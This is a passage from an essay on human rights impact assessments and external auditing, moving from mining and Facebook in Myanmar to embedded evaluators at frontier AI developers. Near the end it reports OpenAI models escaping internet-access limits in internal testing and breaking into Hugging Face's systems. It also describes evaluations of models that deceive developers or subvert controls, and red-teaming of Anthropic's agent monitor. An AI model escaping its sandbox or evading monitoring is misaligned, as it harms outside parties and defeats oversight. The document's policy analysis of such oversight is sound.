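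The effect on people is even harder to isolate. Without a baseline, nobody can compare conditions in San Miguel before the mine with conditions after Goldcorp's reforms. Comparing mines that had an HRIA with mines that did not is also unreliable, because companies are more likely to commission a study where they already have a conflict. Assessed mines might therefore have worse records even if every HRIA had helped.

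An experiment that randomly chose which of a company's mines to assess first could in principle solve this. It would need many mines, an agreed measure of harm and several years, and the company would have to leave some risky sites until last. A more practical method is for researchers to follow individual decisions, recording what the company planned before the assessment, what the assessors advised, what the company then did, and what other pressures it faced to do the same thing. Assessors who keep returning to a site, as they did at the Kayelekera uranium mine in Malawi, can at least see which changes followed their advice and which did not.

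This method suits AI developers better than mining companies, because they make release decisions more often and over shorter periods. Before testing a model, a developer could record the planned release date, safeguards and access. After testing, it could publish what had changed and why. OpenAI's pause on Astra is easier to attribute to an assessment than anything Goldcorp did at Marlin, because the pause followed from a published threshold. For most releases the public sees only the final decision, so it can't tell whether the developer changed the model substantially after testing or had always intended to release it in that form.

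## Deciding when to assess, what to cover and which harms come first

An impact assessment normally takes place while a project is still being planned. Wielga's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* explains that the findings can guide a redesign, and that a company or government can decide not to build at all if the likely harms are severe and unavoidable. Published HRIAs, however, have mostly come later. Few assessments of single sites were public in 2017, and Götzmann's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities* found that most of those were retrospective assessments of mines and other extractive projects.

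Assessing a project later gives better evidence but leaves fewer choices. After five years of mining, an assessor can ask people what happened to their wells. Data on living conditions then help to show what the project has done, whereas before it starts they can only support predictions (Danish Institute for Human Rights, 2020). But after five years the company has spent the money, hired the workers and perhaps moved a village, so it can no longer reroute the access road just by changing the plans.

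### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known HRIA of a technology company, which examined Facebook in Myanmar, came very late. In 2009 fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet access at home. The country began to open up in 2011, after decades of military rule, and by January 2018 it had about 20 million Facebook users, equal to its number of internet users. Most phones came with Facebook already installed, and shopkeepers often set up the customer's account.

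Monks, officials and army officers used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom successive governments had denied citizenship. In 2017 soldiers killed and raped Rohingya people and burned their villages. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh that year, according to The Independent.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists more than a dozen warnings that Facebook received between November 2012 and June 2017. In July 2014, as rumours on Facebook fed riots in Mandalay, activists raised the alarm in a private group they shared with company staff, and nobody answered. When the authorities then blocked Facebook, the academic Matt Schissler asked a contact at the company about it and got an immediate reply. At Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, an employee asked Schissler whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it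 could. Two months later David Madden, the founder of a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff there that Facebook might play the role radio had played in Rwanda.

Much of this history comes from the people who gave the warnings. Meta, Facebook's parent company, declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017 because it was being sued over related matters. But the company's own assessor also wrote that local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012, so the outline is not in serious doubt.

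That assessor was the consultancy BSR. Facebook commissioned and paid for the study, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes work from May to September 2018, including two visits to Myanmar and consultations with around 60 people. UN investigators published their main findings during this work, in August. Facebook released BSR's report in full on 5 November, and the Global Network Initiative, an industry and civil society body that Facebook belongs to, welcomed the publication.

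BSR put security first among seven priorities because hate speech and false rumours could get people killed, this was already happening, and the 2020 elections would probably make it worse. Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's content rules were adequate but badly enforced.

The most disputed finding was about responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm must stop doing so and help repair it. If the harm is only "directly linked" to its products, the company must use its influence over whoever is responsible. BSR judged that Facebook was directly linked to incitement, because users wrote the posts, and that it contributed to harm only when it removed legitimate posts by mistake.

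BSR's tables use the "directly linked" category throughout, although Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) complained that BSR had ignored it. John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, made a better objection ten days after BSR's study came out. He argued that a company contributes to harm if it persistently refuses to make substantial changes that would reduce its part in others' promotion of violence. On that view, BSR needed to ask what Facebook had known, when, and how it had responded, as well as who had written the posts.

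### What BSR's brief left out

BSR's brief made those questions hard to pursue. The Guiding Principles tell companies to "identify and assess" harms, but BSR's stated objective was to "identify and prioritize" them, a difference noted in Opinio Juris. BSR described its priorities and recommendations as forward-looking. Its scope excluded investigating past violations in Myanmar and judging whether Facebook had carried out its own policies effectively.

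*Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) identifies two further gaps. BSR did not examine how News Feed, the algorithm that chooses which posts each user sees, affected human rights. It also did not relate the long persecution of the Rohingya to Facebook's product decisions. BSR cited the UN's findings on anti-Rohingya posts, but its section on discrimination never mentions the Rohingya.

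The omission of News Feed mattered most, because Facebook controlled News Feed but not the army. Facebook already had evidence about its algorithms. Amnesty International cites a 2016 internal presentation which found that the company's recommendation tools led to 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups. BSR left it to Facebook to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, and advised the company to act on the results.

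The late start also affected the advice, because by the time BSR finished, Facebook had already started on much of what an assessor would suggest. Its most drastic step, banning 20 military individuals and organisations in August 2018, came during the study and coincided with the UN's findings. Seven of BSR's 29 key recommendations begin with "continue", one of the words Christopher singles out as too vague.

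Facebook accepted the criticism in general terms. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, wrote for the company that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech and found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. Those percentages leave out the hate speech that Facebook missed altogether. Facebook also said it would show some violent or sensational posts to fewer people, but it did not announce a review of what News Feed was designed to promote.

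In 2022, according to The Independent, Meta said that the assessment still guided its work in Myanmar.

### Would an earlier assessment have helped?

Latonero and Agarwal argue that a study done before Facebook entered Myanmar would have marked the country as a "hot spot", and that later reports of violence would then have justified a pause. The UN investigators likewise recommended that social media companies carry out thorough HRIAs before entering any new market, especially where ethnic or religious tensions are high.

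But people who knew the country travelled to California and told Facebook what could happen, so another document with the same warning might also have changed nothing. As far as outsiders can tell, Facebook lacked a step at which somebody had to answer the warning before the business could proceed.

It is also hard to say when Facebook entered Myanmar, because it had no office or staff there and the phone shops did much of the distribution. But some of its decisions can be dated. In 2016 it extended a programme to Myanmar that let publishers earn money from articles on Facebook, which rewarded whatever attracted most attention. An assessment then could have led Facebook to withhold that one feature from Myanmar, a much smaller step than leaving the country. The Mandalay riots had happened two years earlier, so the company could hardly have claimed that it didn't know the risks.

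The Guiding Principles call for assessments periodically, before a new activity or major decision, and when the surroundings change, for example when social tensions rise. The riots were therefore reason enough for an assessment, even if Facebook had not changed its software.

### Three rules for setting the scope

**Assessors should start from every right and justify each exclusion.** Instead, they often choose a few topics that seem relevant, which Götzmann's first criterion rules out. The criterion does not require equal depth on every right. A sentence may be enough to exclude one, so assessors can spend their time on the few that matter most.

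Frontier AI developers start instead from the short list of catastrophic risks in their safety frameworks. There is a good case for putting the scarcest experts on the worst dangers, but it does not explain why a framework leaves out discrimination, privacy or harm to children. A developer could publish a short table listing each right, whether the model might affect it, and which team or document deals with it, so that readers can see which rights have not been covered.

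**Assessments should cover harm through business partners.** Companies once decided what to cover by how much control they had, so harm to their employees counted for more than harm at a supplier. The Guiding Principles replaced this approach with one that covers all of a company's activities and relationships. For physical sites, Götzmann and colleagues include the supply chain and supporting infrastructure where relevant. PRI's *High-level trends*, guidance from an investors' association, lists an assessment limited to a company's own operations as a warning sign.

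For an AI model, the web of relationships includes the people who label training data, the communities around data centres, and the customers who build products on the model. Kernell and Veiberg wrote their guidance for organisations that buy and use digital products as well as for those that design them. Facebook's case shows how easily an assessment can overlook workers. BSR did not list labour rights among its priorities in Myanmar, where Facebook had no staff, but its main remedy was to hire people, in whatever location, to read threats and look at pictures of violence all day. The scope should include remedies because they can harm people too.

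**The brief should include the option of not proceeding.** If the brief covers only how to improve a project, as it did at Marlin, the assessors cannot recommend dropping it. With AI, there are usually options between a full release and none. A developer can release a model to a small group, leave out a feature, decide not to offer the model for download, or wait. A welfare office can keep its caseworkers instead of adopting an AI system. The brief should list these alternatives, and the assessors should compare them with the plan. Otherwise, a recommendation not to proceed will seem too drastic to take seriously.

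### When to assess an AI system

At least five moments could trigger an assessment. An assessor can learn more at each later one, while the organisation has committed itself further.

| Before | What the assessor can study | What a bad finding could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | The plan, the data and smaller models | Whether to train, on what data and with what security |
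| Wide internal use | What the trained model can do | Which staff and computer systems the model can reach |
| Public release | The model together with its safeguards | Who gets the model, and with which features |
| A major update | Differences from the version already assessed | Whether the update goes out |
| A new use | The people and decisions affected | Whether this organisation uses the model, and who checks its output |

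Developers focus on public release, but some also act earlier, as OpenAI did with Astra. Internal use deserves its own assessment because a model can harm outsiders before release, for example if someone steals it or it acts on outside computer systems.

Anthropic also assesses risk on a schedule, through its regular Risk Reports. An earlier version of its policy, from October 2024, required a new full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed (effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated improvements. A rule like this catches a series of small updates that together make a big difference, but a small amount of extra training can sometimes produce a dangerous new skill without triggering an assessment.

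OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, powerful agents used only inside the company, and significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. It also covered minor updates that brought unexpectedly large gains, though the company has to run some tests to notice them. It makes sense to run a quick automatic test on every update, and a full assessment when the result crosses a threshold set in advance.

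Neither company can assess every new use, because its customers choose most of them. The organisation that deploys the model has to do that, and the EU AI Act requires some of these organisations to do so before first use. But a developer can see patterns that no single customer can. If many welfare offices start to use its model, or if a country where it is popular slides towards civil war, the developer has reason to reassess the model even though it has not changed it. Latonero and Agarwal go further and want continuous assessment, since the data and the surroundings keep changing. Somebody still has to decide when to look more closely, and without named triggers it can easily happen that nobody takes responsibility for a continuous process.

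### Are release cycles too short?

Developers can object that none of this fits their schedule. BSR spent about five months on an assessment covering one country, and a developer may release several models in that time.

Much of the work, however, does not depend on the model. The history of the Rohingya, for example, did not change with each version of Facebook. A developer can study the countries, groups and uses at greatest risk once, keep that study up to date, and test each new model only for what has changed. Assessors can also start while the model is still in training. Early findings can be useful even if they are incomplete, as the Astra tests showed.

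Consultation is harder to speed up. People need time to understand a system before they can say how it might hurt them, and the organisations that help them are small. One person in Myanmar told BSR that "it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us". Asking the same groups about every release would exhaust them, so developers should save consultation for new uses and large changes.

If there still isn't enough time, the developer can release the model later, or release it to fewer people until the assessment is finished. Competition gives developers a reason not to delay, but they still set their own schedules, and few people would accept lack of time as a mining company's reason for not studying a dam.

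### Why severity comes before likelihood

To rank harms by severity, as the Guiding Principles ask, an assessor has to judge three things, which BSR put as questions:

- Scale: how serious is the harm for the person who suffers it?
- Scope: how many people could it affect?
- Remediability: can a remedy restore the victim to the same position as before, or an equivalent one?

There is no formula for combining the criteria for severity, and a harm can be severe on one criterion alone. In Myanmar, mistaken removal of posts could affect all 20 million users, while incitement endangered a smaller number, including minorities and activists. BSR still ranked incitement higher. Incitement can lead to deaths, which are irreversible, while Facebook can restore posts it removed by mistake.

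BSR then estimated how likely each harm was over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much influence the company had, and used the answers to plan its recommendations. Ordinary corporate risk management considers these questions together from the start.

One reason to consider severity before likelihood is that likelihood is often the least reliable number in the assessment. The company that wants to proceed usually supplies it, and a low guess can remove a grave harm from the list before anyone has examined that harm. Delay also matters more when a harm is irreversible. A company can compensate people next year for a late payment, but it cannot reverse a death. Finally, human rights belong to individuals, so a small risk of death for one group is not equivalent to a frequent inconvenience for another, even if the total expected harm is the same.

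The same reasoning supports the rule that benefits to some people do not cancel harm to others. In Götzmann's example of a boomtown, the people who get the new jobs may not be the people whose housing and health suffer. BSR's assessment listed online commerce and a programme for women entrepreneurs alongside hate speech. BSR did not claim that the benefits made up for the harm, but a company can easily use such a list to suggest that they do.

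Benefits still count in deciding whether to deploy a model. One that helps doctors find tumours may save lives, and withholding it can also harm people. But these benefits do not remove the duty to prevent harm to individual patients where possible and to remedy it otherwise.

### Where expected loss works better

The main alternative to ranking harms by severity is to rank them by expected loss, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. This works well for frequent, similar and repairable harms when there are records of how often they occur. For example, a bank deciding which of two billing errors to fix first should count the customers affected and the money involved. Expected loss also helps a company compare remedies, because severity is useful for deciding where to start but little help in deciding how much to spend.

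Both methods have trouble with rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, enough to put the risk at the top of most lists. But if the true chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only 10 deaths, and nobody can tell from records of past attacks which estimate is right. Many organisations add to the problem by scoring likelihood and impact from one to five and multiplying the two scores. A very unlikely catastrophe then scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is lower than the 5 × 2 = 10 for a common nuisance with an impact of two.

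Ranking harms by severity keeps a catastrophe on the list whichever estimate of its probability is right. But anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so the assessor needs some evidence of how it could happen before giving it priority. Capability tests supply part of that evidence. Once a risk is on the list, rough probabilities become useful again for comparing safeguards. One that cuts the chance of an attack by 90% does far more good than one that cuts it by 10%, even if nobody knows the chance itself.

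A developer should therefore use severity to decide what to examine, and expected loss, with its uncertainty stated, to choose between safeguards.

### An invented example: screening benefit claims

Suppose a welfare office plans to use an AI system to screen claims from 200,000 people a year. The system would wrongly refuse 4,000 of them (2%) and delay payment to 60,000 others by a day. There would also be a 1% chance each year of a leak that reveals the addresses of 300 claimants who are hiding from violent partners.

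The office uses a five-point scale to calculate expected loss. A day's delay gets one point, and a wrongful refusal or an exposed address gets five.

| Harm (all figures invented) | People expected per year | Points each | Expected loss | Rank by expected loss | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day delay | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrongful refusal | 4,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 2 | 2 |
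| Exposed address | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking the harms by severity reverses the order. The leak comes first because it could get someone killed, which cannot be remedied. People whom the system wrongly refuses lose money for food and rent, and back pay after an appeal will not undo an eviction. Most of the 60,000 people affected by the delay are no worse off a day later. An assessor could reasonably rank the refusals above the leak, because the refusals are certain to happen and affect more people, but hardly anyone would put the delay first.

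A defender of expected loss would blame the five-point scale, and would be partly right. Delays rank above refusals only if one refusal counts for less than 15 delays. If each wrongly refused claimant goes 45 days without payment, the refusals add up to 180,000 days and the delays to 60,000, so the two methods rank those two harms in the same order. The leak would still come last unless the office counted one exposed address as worse than 20,000 one-day delays. Many people would accept that ratio when a life is at stake, but few offices would put it in writing.

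Even if it ranks harms by severity, the office still has to deal with the delay. If a simple software change would remove the delay, the office should make that change now. It should also look for people among the 60,000 who would lose their home over a single late payment, since their cases belong with the severe ones.

Now suppose the system pays the remaining 136,000 people a week sooner. That is a good reason to want the system, but it doesn't help the people it wrongly refuses pay their rent. The office could keep most of the benefit by letting the system approve claims and sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker. This would be easy to arrange before launch, but much harder a year later if the office had let the caseworkers go.

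## Choosing and paying the assessor

The welfare office in the example above will probably hire a consultant to carry out its assessment, agree on a fee and a deadline, and read the draft before anyone else does. Mining companies usually do the same. They can call the consultant independent because the consultant is not on the payroll, but readers learn little from that about how freely the consultant can report bad news.

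### How pressure works without fraud

Suppose five honest consultants differ only in how readily they call a harm severe. A mining company reads their earlier reports and hires the one least likely to do so. The company gets a mild report even though nobody has distorted a finding, and the stricter consultants get less work.

The consultant comes under more pressure once the work begins. The company provides the car, the interpreter and a list of people to meet. It checks the draft for errors and asks the consultant to write that villagers "allege" that guards beat them. That request is defensible, because the consultant did not see the beatings, but many such requests can together weaken the report even if each is defensible. The consultant also has a reason to agree to them, because the company is planning another mine and will need another assessment.

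Evidence of this comes from other trades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

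Consultants also have a reason to resist pressure to whitewash, because lenders and investors will stop trusting a firm that does. But outsiders never see most HRIAs, so a consultant's reputation with clients probably matters more than its reputation with readers.

### Seven questions about independence

"Independent" is too vague a word to check. It is more useful to ask who holds each of the powers that a client can use to influence a report:

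1. Who selects the assessor?
2. Who pays, and does any of the fee depend on the client accepting the report?
3. Who sets the scope, and can the assessor widen it after finding something unexpected?
4. Who controls access to sites, documents and staff?
5. Who edits the report, and who decides if the two sides disagree about a sentence?
6. Who may publish it, and how soon?
7. Who hires the assessor next time?

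Anyone with the contract can answer most of these questions, which is a good reason to publish contracts. Assessments are often independent in some respects but not others. Goldcorp paid for the Marlin assessment, for example, but a steering committee chose the consultants. BSR had editorial control over its assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, but Facebook's past conduct was outside the assessment's scope.

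The last question is the easiest to forget because the contract for the current job doesn't cover it. Even an assessor who is completely free to publish may soften its criticism to avoid losing the next contract.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits rather than HRIAs. Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. In the part of the system that Duflo and her co-authors studied, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

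The Gujarat High Court, which created the system, had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

The system still worked badly. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about US$200 to US$300. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

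With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have such an audit. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
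- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced and typically came ten days after the audit. The colleges could not compete for these audits themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

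Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less suspicion than much lower readings would have.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When the researchers compared each of these firms with itself, they still found more truthful reporting at the plants that could not dismiss the firm, so the improvement was not simply the result of recruiting more honest people.

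The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The average effect was modest, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

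The audits therefore changed behaviour because a regulator was ready to punish what they revealed. Without that threat, honest auditors would have produced more accurate figures, but pollution might not have fallen.

### What carries over from Gujarat

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can offset an auditor's higher pay with a bribe. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. Random assignment of auditors fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. They also have some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

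The study has two limits as a model for reform. The pool was filled with money raised for the study, so nobody tested whether the plants would have tolerated a compulsory levy. The study also lasted only two years, and plants and auditors might need longer than that to find ways around the new rules.

HRIAs also differ from pollution audits in a more basic way, because two honest assessors can interview the same village and disagree about how severe a harm is, whereas two laboratories testing the same wastewater should get nearly the same number. A second team could still check parts of an HRIA, for instance by returning to a random fifth of the households to ask whether the report describes them correctly. But it could not precisely score the accuracy of the first team's judgement, and paying assessors for agreement might only teach them to guess what the others will write.

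Only part of an AI assessment can be checked by repeating it. A second evaluator can rerun a test of hacking ability or attack the same safeguard, so it is feasible to check the first assessor's results and pay for accuracy. No one can check the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable by rerunning a test.

Governments have been slow to try any of this. In 2013 Duflo and her co-authors knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left the requirement out of the law it passed.

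### From testing a model to working inside the company

Until recently, an outside evaluator of a frontier model usually received remote access to a nearly finished version shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, sometimes with free use of its models, though some declined the money. It never made payment depend on the results.

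The terms on publication were much stricter. An assessor needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract classed the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors published reports. But readers could not know what an assessor had wanted to include and could not.

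By the following spring, some developers were sharing more with assessors. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

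In March 2026, METR also tried a new arrangement known as an embedded assessment, in which the evaluator works inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

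Demand for this kind of access grew after an accident at OpenAI. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

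Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers and sells that expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound, because an evaluator who arrives a few days before release cannot examine what a model did inside the company three months earlier.

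In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe as ongoing. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of Microsoft and xAI expressed general support.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what such a promise should mean. Their letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions.

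1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons, such as security or privacy.
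4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Several signatories work for organisations that would do these assessments, including the head of Transluce, which studies how AI models behave. That may explain the letter's attention to funding, but not why it leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. The letter's conditions would prevent a developer from hiring its own subsidiary, but the developer could still choose the most lenient of the qualified candidates.

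### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own safety rules.

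OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They differ a good deal.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size OpenAI or the evaluators have disclosed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

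Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than US$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well be valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to an audit, and OpenAI should describe it that way.

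Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any request for further access. Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

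Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two limits. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording could cover most of the evidence. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

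The restriction on internal models matters most for an assessment before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the committee will know, but the public won't find out until OpenAI releases the model, at the earliest. The finding can still change the decision to release it if the committee is willing to act without outside pressure.

Apollo's terms are stricter about using conversations with employees but a little better on redactions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

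NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An OpenAI engineer with a serious worry might want the anonymity that participants at Marlin asked for, but this rule makes that hard to provide.

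Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show what staff say to each other when no assessor is present. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

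Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so Altman's promise remains unfulfilled, though the agreements clearly improve on the contracts of a year earlier. The biggest improvement may be that Transluce and Apollo can publicly describe the conditions they work under. If an evaluator could not see the Slack messages, it can say so, and readers can give its conclusions less weight.

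### Comparing the arrangements

The table applies the seven questions to the audits in Gujarat, the Transluce pilot and the Evaluator Forum's letter.

| Question | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The company, among independent organisations |
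| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | OpenAI pays no fee, only computing and workspace costs | Left open, but pay cannot depend on findings |
| Who sets the scope? | The audit rules | The audit rules | OpenAI and Transluce, by negotiation | Left open, but evaluators choose their methods |
| Who controls access? | The plant knows the date of each visit | The same, plus surprise repeat checks | OpenAI | Evaluators get what senior staff get |
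| Who edits? | The auditor | The auditor | Transluce, subject to redactions | The evaluator, subject to narrow redactions |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public; the board committee gets the full version | The public, with direct access to the board |
| Who hires next time? | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI and Transluce, on terms still open | The company, though funding should survive bad findings |

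Transluce does better than the old Gujarat auditors on money and publication, but it is in much the same position on selection and future work. It intends to return for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final, so it will be writing its first report while negotiating the second assessment. Transluce may well resist the pressure to go easy on OpenAI, because it is a nonprofit that takes no fee and it would lose its standing with other researchers if it gave in. But readers have to trust that it will resist, and good terms should make that trust less necessary.

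An evaluator that refuses payment from developers needs other funding, and donors may not have enough money for continuous work at every large developer. If unpaid evaluators cannot meet the demand, companies will turn to paid ones, perhaps on worse terms. The Gujarat pool suggests that it would be better to pay auditors well with money the client does not control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in choosing Anthropic's outside reviewers, so the managers whose work is under review can't choose them alone. This is a small safeguard, weaker than having an outsider assign the reviewers. OpenAI could give its Safety and Security Committee the same power without anyone's permission.

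### The White House accord

Demand for assessors is about to grow quickly. Under a September 2026 accord with the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they are also to form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. By 31 January, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

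The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor must examine or who will read the result. A company could keep the promise by signing a contract on December 31 for an audit with no end date. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of carrying out the accord, which he finds plausible.

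Setting a deadline for hiring an auditor, without setting terms for the work, recreates the old Gujarat system. Companies must hire an auditor but can choose any they like. Gujarat at least had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

On the other hand, six rich companies now need auditors within weeks of each other, and few organisations are qualified, so good evaluators have unusual bargaining power for now. They could agree to refuse any contract that doesn't meet the Evaluator Forum's conditions. Their advantage will shrink as new audit firms enter the market, some of which will compete by asking for less access. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that requires yearly audits of large developers, so the habits that form this winter may last.

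### Levels of assurance

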